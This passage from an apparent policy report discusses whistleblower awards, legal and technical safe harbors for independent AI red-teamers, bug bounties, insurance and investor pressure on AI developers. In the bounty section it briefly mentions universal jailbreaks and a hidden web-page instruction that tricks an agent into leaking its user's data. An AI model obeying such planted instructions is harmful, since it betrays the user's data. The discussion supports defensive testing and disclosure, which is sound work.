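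Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct considered normal last month was now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". They say their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. Korbak and the others are not neutral witnesses, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff that would test the claim. But it is plausible, because Korbak's job required him to talk to outsiders and, by his account, he lost it because of how he did so.

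A clear explanation would reduce the fear. If OpenAI had shown that the three gave away model designs, an engineer with no plans to do so could feel safer. The company may have good reasons to stay silent in public, including the researchers' privacy, the risk of a lawsuit and the need to keep the designs secret. It could still give each person written reasons or let someone independent check the evidence. Tolerating leaks would also do harm, because a company that can't trust its staff with secrets will share less with them and with outside assessors.

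The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR or to limit what assessors could see. OpenAI kept METR as one of the assessors in its November pilots. The fear about limited access was closer to what happened, since OpenAI decides which employees Apollo Research's team may talk to.

### Would cash awards suit AI?

Some existing whistleblower awards could apply to AI companies. If a developer lied to a government customer about its safety tests, an employee might be able to sue under the False Claims Act. Now that Anthropic's shares are publicly traded, an employee who showed the SEC that the company had misled investors about a serious danger might qualify for an award. A new program could extend awards to violations of AI safety laws.

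Such awards would have to be large. Suppose the engineer has a one-in-three chance of being fired after reporting, roughly the rate in the False Claims Act lawsuits. The expected loss is a third of $1.15 million, or about $383,000. If the report has a 30% chance of leading to a fine, the engineer needs an award of about $1.28 million to break even. At the SEC's maximum rate, 30% of the fine, the fine would have to be at least $4.3 million. That is more than the Illinois act allows even for a repeat violation. The proposed FRONTIER Act's fines of up to $1 million a day could reach that amount in five days.

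Daily fines would also give employees a reason to delay reporting, since someone due 10% of the total would gain up to $100,000 for each day they waited. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and an AI program would need the same rule.

Critics worry that awards attract weak claims and encourage employees to bypass their own company, which may understand the problem better than a regulator does. The 2019 paper by Dey and colleagues gives them some support, because only half of the whistleblowers had reported internally before they went to the authorities. But these employees were less likely to report internally when the company was poorly governed, which is sensible. In the 2021 study, larger awards did not make internal reports less common. Bypassing the company could still be more harmful in AI, because a developer can withdraw a model in hours, while an official may need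 weeks to understand the report. An award that depended on documents would also give employees a reason to copy more confidential files than they needed.

Whistleblower programs can also be badly run. A Bloomberg investigation found that the SEC's program often ignored its own rules, hid much of its work from the public, and enriched law firms that had hired former agency officials. An AI agency would have to keep even more of its evidence secret, so outsiders would find it harder to notice favoritism.

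The main obstacle is that a danger that breaks no law leads to no fine, so there is no money to share with the employee who reported it. The government could instead pay a fixed sum from public funds, but an official would then have to judge whether a catastrophe that had not happened had been likely enough to justify the payment. Employees would also have a reason to exaggerate the dangers they report.

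Compensation would fit these cases better. A fund could replace the salary and shares of anyone who lost a job after a reasonable report, whether or not the report led to a penalty. Nobody would profit from exaggerating, and the study of unemployment benefits suggests that people make more valid complaints when losing a job would hurt them less financially. The fund would still have to decide why the person lost the job, but it could avoid most of that dispute by paying at once and recovering the money later from whichever side was at fault. As a simpler change that would help in the meantime, Sayidali and colleagues propose that Congress state explicitly that taking back an employee's equity counts as retaliation.

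## Protection for outside researchers who test without an invitation

Some people who expose problems at AI companies have never worked for one and have no agreement with one. Independent researchers, for example, were the first to reveal that OpenAI's agents had been using an abandoned German website. Uninvited testers usually see only the released product, which is much less than an embedded assessor sees. Their advantage is that the company cannot choose the tester or the question, narrow the scope, edit the findings or end the work by letting a contract lapse.

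Having more uninvited testers also raises d, the chance of detection. Suppose ten researchers each have an independent 2% chance of discovering a skipped safeguard. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With e × L at $250 million, as before, the company's expected loss is about $46 million, more than the $20 million it saves. If fear of the company keeps seven of the ten away, the chance falls to about 6% and the expected loss to about $15 million, so skipping the safeguard is profitable again.

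### What happened after the first public audit

In 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed whether a face was male or female. They used photographs of members of parliament, chosen to include similar numbers of men and women, and of people with lighter and darker skin. All three products made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the companies their findings that December and published them in February 2018 as Gender Shades, which named the companies.

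*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named. The table gives the percentage of faces each product misclassified.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
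| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9 | 1.6 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7 | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6 | Not tested | 22.5 |

The audit probably influenced the companies it named. Their products improved most for the group the audit found they served worst, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they announced new versions. IBM released its new version 66 days after the private warning, and the other two companies took about six months.

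It is harder to establish how much of the improvement came from publicity. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by an average of about 22 percentage points at the three named companies. Isolating the effect of being named would require subtracting the improvement at companies that were not named, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they may have been improving too. Those two were also not chosen at random, and the publicity had reached Kairos, which responded publicly to the first audit. The named companies also learned about a fault they may not have known about, and might have fixed it without press coverage. Buolamwini was also assessing the effect of her own earlier study.

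The improvement was also narrow. A later US government study tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The companies' own figures still needed checking too. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only the answers its software was most confident about.

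### What deters outside testers

Buolamwini and Gebru could test the products as any paying developer would. But a researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will help with a crime has to try to make it do so, and the terms of service usually forbid that. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and found that the terms let companies close a researcher's account, often without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

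"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended one of the paper's co-authors, the artist Reid Southen, without warning after he helped show that its image generator imitated copyrighted pictures. Repeated suspensions can cost a tester hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions, and opening a new account is difficult if the company has blocked the tester's credit card and email address. A suspension also ends any other research that depends on the account.

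Two American laws add the threat of a lawsuit. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization, and it is unclear when tricking a model counts as unauthorized use. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 for AI testing, but the US Copyright Office recommended against it in 2024, largely because it thought the obstacles came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from that law. OpenAI has already accused the New York Times of hacking ChatGPT to produce evidence for the newspaper's copyright lawsuit against it.

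Few AI companies have sued researchers, but the threat of a lawsuit can still deter people. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying the social network X for fear that Elon Musk would sue them. Fellow AI researchers told Longpre's group that they chose milder subjects than they otherwise would have, or shared their most sensitive findings only with friends. These accounts come from informal conversations with people who went ahead with safety research, so they leave out anyone who abandoned it altogether.

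### Two kinds of safe harbor

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish conduct that meets stated conditions. Longpre and colleagues propose two kinds. Under a legal safe harbor, the company promises not to sue. It treats the research as authorized under the computer-misuse law, gives up claims under section 1201, and waives any terms of service that forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the company says the research was done in good faith.

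Under a technical safe harbor, the company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalize the researcher's account. A company that never sues can still stop the research by closing an account. The company can offer this protection in two ways. It can let a university or nonprofit approve researchers in advance, with that institution giving them access under its own name and taking responsibility for any misuse. Or it can let suspended researchers appeal, preferably to an independent reviewer, and reinstate those who were acting properly. Advance approval prevents interruptions, but the company may choose only friendly partners. An appeal is open to more people but comes after the work has stopped.

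In return, researchers must stay within the systems the company has opened to testing, report flaws promptly, avoid disrupting the service and leave other people's data alone. If they come across private data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. They also keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, so the company can fix it.

Who judges whether a researcher has met these conditions matters as much as the conditions themselves. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic each reserved the sole right to decide whether someone was acting in good faith. A researcher whose findings embarrass the company would depend for protection on the company's opinion of their motives. Longpre and colleagues want standards under which the researcher could later defend their conduct in court.

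A company cannot promise researchers that they won't be prosecuted. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute good-faith security research. But a lawyer at HackerOne, a company that runs bug-reporting programs, said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). For instance, someone who shows that a chatbot encourages self-harm may not have found a security flaw in the usual sense. Creating some kinds of images is a crime even for a tester, and only a change in the law or in prosecutors' policy could protect testers who do so.

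*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, also supported a safe harbor for outside researchers. SB 53, which California enacted a few months later, protects some employees but not these researchers. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies can act without legislation by publishing explicit permission to test and a promise not to retaliate.

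### Reporting flaws and paying for them

Gender Shades followed a procedure from computer security called coordinated disclosure. The tester tells the company about the problem privately, gives it a fixed time to respond, and then publishes whether or not the company has fixed it. The private warning gives the company a chance to repair the flaw before criminals can exploit it, and the deadline prevents the company from delaying publication indefinitely.

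*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) adapts this procedure to AI and makes three proposals. The first is a standard report form, so that a company can reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. The second is for companies to accept reports about a wide range of flaws, under rules that protect the person reporting. The third is a shared system that sends each report to everyone the flaw affects. This is especially useful in AI because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. Anthropic currently asks anyone who finds a flaw in several companies' services to report it to each company separately.

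Companies also pay for some reports, through programs called bug bounties. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that, as of August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in its chatbots' responses. Anthropic now pays up to $35,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a technique that reliably gets around its safeguards across many different requests.

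However, bounties give the company much of the control that it lacks over an uninvited tester. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* admits people by application, focuses on questions the company has written about biological threats, and requires a nondisclosure agreement. Participants cannot publish a flaw without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI also requires an application and a nondisclosure agreement for its biology bounty. Secrecy is sensible for a method of extracting instructions for a weapon, but it is harder to justify once the method no longer works. A secret report can lead to a repair, but it cannot put pressure on the company as Gender Shades did. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* adds that OpenAI does not disclose which reports it has accepted or why, so outsiders can't tell how well its program works.

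### What companies had promised by late 2026

Companies now pay more for reports than in 2024, but they have been slower to protect people who test on their own initiative. Several leading companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would encourage outside reports, but Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported in February 2025 that none of the seven developers reviewed by Longpre and colleagues offered comprehensive protection.

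OpenAI has gone further than most. After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, it extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. In March 2026, it opened a public bounty for safety problems, such as a hidden instruction on a web page that tricks an AI agent into leaking its user's data (OpenAI, 2026). The trick must work at least half the time. The program does not pay for jailbreaks, although occasional private campaigns do. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company raised its largest reward in November, but this does not help researchers whose subject is outside the program.

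Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email but does not clearly protect the people who look for them. In the February 2025 version of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises not to sue people who test its computer systems in good faith, as judged by Anthropic alone. The policy excludes adversarial testing of the models. Researchers must wait for Anthropic's written notice before they publish. Anthropic says it wants only to coordinate the timing, but the policy sets no deadline after which researchers could publish anyway. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, the company can suspend an account if it only suspects a violation.

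Companies can instead adopt standard terms that HackerOne (2026) published in January, under which a company authorizes good-faith AI research, promises not to sue, and waives some of its terms of service. The announcement listed Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but did not name any company that had adopted the new terms. In May, HackerOne's record for one Anthropic program showed that the program had adopted the older safe harbor for security research, but the entry for AI research was blank. Anthropic has since moved reports to another program, so the blank entry is weak evidence of its current position.

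Google made a smaller concession in December, after a developer who used its coding tool, Antigravity, lost access to an entire Google account. Following protests, Google promised that users who broke Antigravity's rules would lose access only to that tool, according to *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026). A safety tester would keep their email but could still lose access to the product they were testing.

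### Europe's right of access to data

Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a regulator can order the largest online platforms to give researchers data. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organization, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding and can keep the data secure. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and they must publish their results free of charge.

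If the regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it does not have the data or if giving access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, and it must suggest another way to meet the request. The regulator then decides. Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data under the detailed rules only since October 2025, so there has been little time to see the results.

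A separate part of the law covers data that is already public, such as posts anyone can read. The European Commission fined X partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data, which X's terms prohibited them from collecting automatically. An American researcher in the same position would have had to rely on X's goodwill.

The European right would be valuable for AI because researchers cannot answer some questions by testing a chatbot from outside. Only the company knows, for example, how many teenagers discuss suicide with its chatbot and how the chatbot usually replies. But the right applies only to services that the Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines, and does not cover models that a developer uses only internally. It also gives researchers access to data but not permission to attack a model, so they would still need a safe harbor.

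### Would a safe harbor protect malicious users?

Companies have good reason to worry that criminals will call themselves researchers. A request for help with a biological weapon looks the same in the logs whatever the person's motive. A company that has promised not to close researchers' accounts may therefore hesitate to close the account of someone who makes such a request.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection should depend on what people do rather than who they say they are. Suppose two people find the same way around a safeguard. One reports it the next day, deletes the dangerous output and tells nobody else for 90 days. The other sells the method and claims to be a researcher only after the company notices. The second has broken the conditions for protection and can still be sued or prosecuted. This answer is convincing for lawsuits, because a court examines the conduct afterwards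 and can check whether the person met the conditions.

The answer is weaker for accounts, because the company has to decide while the conduct is still going on. Suppose it suspends 1,000 accounts, of which 20 belong to researchers. If anyone can get an account back by claiming to be a researcher, and all 20 researchers and 480 others do so, only 4% of the claims are true. If the company instead requires a flaw report filed before the suspension, perhaps 15 of the researchers and 5 of the others can produce one, and 75% of the claims are true. The company would still wrongly restore five accounts, and five researchers would lose theirs because they had not yet written anything up.

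Registering researchers in advance would reduce both errors. Anthropic already requires participants in its public bounty to use a HackerOne email address for their accounts, which helps it tell testers from other users. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, a company could reasonably suspend accounts first, promise a quick independent appeal, and reserve uninterrupted access for researchers a university has vouched for. For questions such as whether a chatbot is biased or flatters its users, mistakenly reinstating someone would do little harm, so the company could let anyone who follows the rules run tests.

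## Pressure from insurers, customers and investors

A bad audit report costs a company little unless someone acts on it, such as an insurer that raises the company's premium, a customer that cancels a contract or investors who sell their shares. In the earlier inequality, each of these responses raises L, the loss a company suffers after a finding, and none requires a court or a regulator. But insurers, customers and investors mostly care about their own losses, which can be much smaller than the harm to everyone else.

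### How a premium can pay for a safeguard

Suppose an AI company has a 5% chance each year of causing $200 million of damage that it would have to pay for. A safeguard costing $3 million a year would reduce the chance to 3%. Without insurance, the safeguard cuts the company's expected yearly loss from $10 million to $6 million, so it is worth its $3 million cost.

Now suppose the company buys full insurance for $12.5 million, the expected loss plus 25% for the insurer's costs and profit. If the premium stays the same whatever the company does, the company would spend $3 million on the safeguard and save nothing. Economists use the term moral hazard for this tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

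The insurer can restore the incentive by tying the premium to an audit. If an auditor confirms that the safeguard works, expected claims fall to $6 million and the premium to $7.5 million. The company saves $5 million, enough to pay for the safeguard and a $1 million audit. It gets this discount every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. But the discount would not pay for the $20 million safeguard in the running example.

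Insurers can also inspect a company, refuse to cover it until it meets a safety standard, or make it pay part of each loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard that coverage creates. Making the company pay part of the loss may not be enough. If the company above had to pay the first $50 million of any claim, the safeguard would save it only $1 million (2% of $50 million).

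The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the state's AI policy report, argues that insurance probably won't work unless companies are legally liable for the damage they cause. A company that never has to compensate its victims has little reason to buy cover.

### Why AI is hard to insure

Insurers normally base premiums on past claims, and AI has produced few. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that insurers also have no trusted outside source for judging catastrophic AI risks. Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act, whose licensed auditors could become such a source. Good audits may therefore have to exist before insurers can reward them.

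AI failures can also produce many claims at once. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system that approves an entire production run of defective goods. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects $10 million in claims a year, and if the businesses fail independently, it will very rarely have to pay more than $25 million. If they all depend on one AI model with a hidden flaw, there may instead be a 1% chance that all 1,000 file claims in the same year. The expected cost is the same, but the insurer now needs $1 billion available to pay them.

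The largest disasters are too big for any insurer to cover. Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurance for one company at about $20 billion. In the earlier example, where a company with $20 billion in assets caused $200 billion of damage, its assets and the largest possible policy together would leave $160 billion unpaid. Ordinary policies would pay far less, since they almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

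Some proposals address harm that exceeds what a company can pay. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, envisions governments covering risks that private insurers cannot, while Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* favors punitive damages. Either could give a company a reason to care about such harm, but someone would still have to estimate the risk.

Insurers have sometimes priced risks well with little data. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected one serious reactor accident per 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated one per 20,000 years, and later experience was closer to the insurers' figure. But insurers completely failed to price large-scale terrorism before the attacks of September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion. They priced the danger they had recognized better than the one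 they had barely considered, and AI may produce both kinds.

### The insurance market in late 2026

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so insurers often covered losses from it without having priced them. This "silent AI" cover is now shrinking. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One form, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the form's definition of the term, which includes any trained system that can create content or responses.

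The definition is broad enough to cause disputes. If an engineer uses a chatbot while designing a ladder and the ladder breaks, the insurer and the manufacturer could disagree about whether the injury arose out of AI. The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The warning is reasonable, although brokers have an interest in keeping cover available.

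Some insurers are excluding AI from their policies, while others have started to cover it explicitly. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) finds that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most clients have not checked theirs. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) describes one insurer adding AI to its intellectual property policy. In October, *Does AI need its own insurance market?* (Snape, 2026) found that dedicated AI policies were becoming more common, though much of the risk still fell under older kinds of policy.

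The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, ties insurance to audits more directly than any other company. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched with $15 million from investors including an Anthropic cofounder. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Outside auditors check whether an AI agent meets them. AIUC issued its first policy to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. The policy covers leaked data and financial losses from an agent's false statements (TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026)).

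AIUC's insurance model is close to the numerical example above, but it covers companies against product faults. This gives a frontier developer no reason to prevent a catastrophe or to control models it uses only internally. Businesses have so far kept using AI while their insurers exclude it, often without noticing the exclusion. This suggests that Neely (2026) is wrong to claim, in *AIUC $40m*, that "an uninsurable agent is an undeployable one".

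### Nuclear power's inspectors

In nuclear power, insurance did become part of a strong inspection system. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down in March 1979. That December, the companies that ran American reactors created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. They feared the public would not tolerate another accident, whichever company caused it.

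The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill described INPO's methods when it looked for a model for offshore drilling. About 20 inspectors visited each site every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on long loan from the industry, and the rest came from other companies for that inspection only. They spent two weeks on site and several more on preparation and review. They avoided checklists because they did not want plants to treat safety as a matter of ticking boxes.

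INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. At the dinner afterwards, INPO recognized only the sites with a 1.

The grades also affected insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the companies own jointly, could see INPO's grades and charged the best plants less. It required its customers to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight, and none had ever left. Its insurance covers damage to the plant and lost power. Separate policies cover harm to the public, with $500 million of private insurance per site and a total of more than $16 billion available after an accident, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

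INPO showed its influence at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, where inspectors had found employees asleep on the job. The federal regulator closed the plant in response to INPO's concerns. INPO then criticized the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several executives lost their jobs.

Safety improved during these years. According to figures from INPO's president in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year to typically none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell to a sixth of its earlier level. INPO probably contributed, but there was no comparison group, and the federal regulator was also inspecting the plants. Insurance alone had not prevented the Three Mile Island accident, even though the plant's liability insurer carried out inspections. Trout thinks jointly owned insurers do better,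 since each member pays for the others' carelessness.

AI developers lack several of the conditions that helped INPO.

| Condition | American nuclear power | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors examine | Fixed sites and a few known designs | Models and settings that can change within weeks |
| Rivalry | Most companies served separate regions | Developers compete for the same customers and staff |
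| Shared alarm | A meltdown threatened the whole industry | Serious incidents, but none has stopped the industry's growth |
| Power behind the inspectors | A regulator could close a plant | Developers can end most outside assessments |
| Insurance | The joint insurer required inspection | No insurer has similar power over developers |

Competition is the hardest of these to overcome. Inspectors from a rival developer would learn its secrets, and an agreement among competitors to delay a release could break antitrust law. Trout proposes a law requiring the few largest developers to insure against specified catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they jointly own. A company could not meet the requirement just by insuring itself through a subsidiary. This would give developers a financial reason to inspect one another, although they would also share an interest in keeping bad results quiet.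 INPO's grades were secret too, so the public had to rely on the regulator.

### Cyber insurance as a warning

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurance largely failed to make companies safer. Insurers mostly assessed clients with questionnaires, which missed important details such as how a company had set up its encryption. They based premiums mainly on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often got no discount. An insurer that asked for a thorough inspection risked losing the client to a less demanding competitor.

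Insurers also learned less from attacks than they could have. The lawyers they hired to oversee investigations sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because victims might use the record in court. RUSI's *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* similarly concludes that cyber insurance has improved security less than governments and businesses might hope.

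Defenders of insurer pressure point to multi-factor authentication, which makes users confirm their identity in a second way. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make it standard. This is plausible, and it suggests that insurers can spread a safeguard that is cheap, well understood and easy to check, but few safeguards against dangerous AI behavior are all three.

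Trout points out that cyber insurers have usually made money, and that they paid out only 32.4% of premiums in 2017 despite two major attacks that year. But an insurer can profit by setting the average premium correctly and excluding the worst losses, without knowing which clients are careful. If insurers were willing to write policies worth billions for frontier developers, they might examine each developer more closely, because there are so few of them and a million-dollar audit is affordable for a policy that large.

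### What customers ask for

Business customers have begun to ask AI suppliers for proof of security, and *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes the AIUC certificate as one way to provide it. ElevenLabs' policy is some evidence that a supplier will accept outside checks to reassure customers, but it does not show that the checks made the product safer.

Governments can ask more of suppliers because they buy so much. American agencies generally require cloud services to pass a security assessment under a program called FedRAMP. The supplier usually hires an accredited outside assessor to carry it out. Amazon and Google have obtained FedRAMP approval for services that let agencies use Anthropic's Claude. Purchasing rules can therefore get companies to accept audits, but these audits cover the service's security, not whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

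A government could require safety audits in its contracts and make cancellation automatic after a serious failure. If cancellation would cost a company $250 million and the auditor had a 10% chance of finding a skipped safeguard, the expected loss from skipping it would be $25 million, enough to justify keeping the $20 million safeguard. The threat would work only if the agency were willing to lose the product. An agency that depends on one model may prefer to accept a promise to improve.

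### Published safety ratings

Ratings could help customers who cannot commission an audit. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies using public information and questionnaires. In the December 2025 ratings, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people.

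The grades are easy to understand and embarrass companies, but they depend heavily on what the companies disclose. There is little evidence that a poor grade has driven customers away or changed how a company builds its models. The comparison with the Foundation Model Transparency Index is discouraging, because average scores fell even though the companies knew that researchers were scoring them.

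### Shareholders and Anthropic's listing

Shareholders can propose that a company report on its AI risks. In 2024 a proposal for a report on Apple's use of AI got 37.5% of the votes, which is high for a request that management opposed. Such proposals are usually only advisory even when they pass. They are also hard to pass at companies whose founders hold shares with extra votes. If founders with 60% of the votes oppose a proposal, it gets only 20% even if it wins half of the remaining votes. Anthropic's new investors face this obstacle, since the founders control a majority of the votes.

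The duty to disclose may matter more than voting. To list its shares in November 2026, Anthropic had to describe its risks in a prospectus, and it can be sued for misleading investors about anything important. Sellers reports that the prospectus disclosed an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission and uncapped promises to compensate others. Anthropic's insurance had also not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Investors can now factor these costs into the share price.

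As a listed company, Anthropic must also publish regular financial reports and disclose a cyberattack on its own systems within four business days of judging it material. The theft of a model would probably qualify. A Claude agent breaking into another company's systems might not, because the rule covers harm to Anthropic's own systems and data. Securities law protects investors, so it requires disclosure of a danger to the public only if that danger could affect the value of their shares. The listing is too recent to show whether these duties have changed Anthropic's conduct.

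### Do buyers and investors want safety?

Many buyers and investors reward capability and speed more than safety. A customer who picks the most capable model gets the benefit immediately, while strangers would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Trout therefore expects markets to discipline companies reasonably well for faults that hurt their own customers, but poorly for disasters whose victims are other people. Trout also notes that venture capital encourages start-ups to take large risks to grow very fast.

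Suppose investors own a company worth $10 billion. Releasing a risky model has a 95% chance of raising its value by $2 billion and a 5% chance of causing $200 billion of damage and bankrupting it. The investors' expected gain is 0.95 × $2 billion − 0.05 × $10 billion = $1.4 billion, so they favor the release. The expected damage is 0.05 × $200 billion = $10 billion, nearly all of which would fall on other people.

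A pension fund with shares across the whole economy might see this differently, because a disaster on that scale would damage its other investments. Such funds have the best financial reason of any investors to ask for audits.
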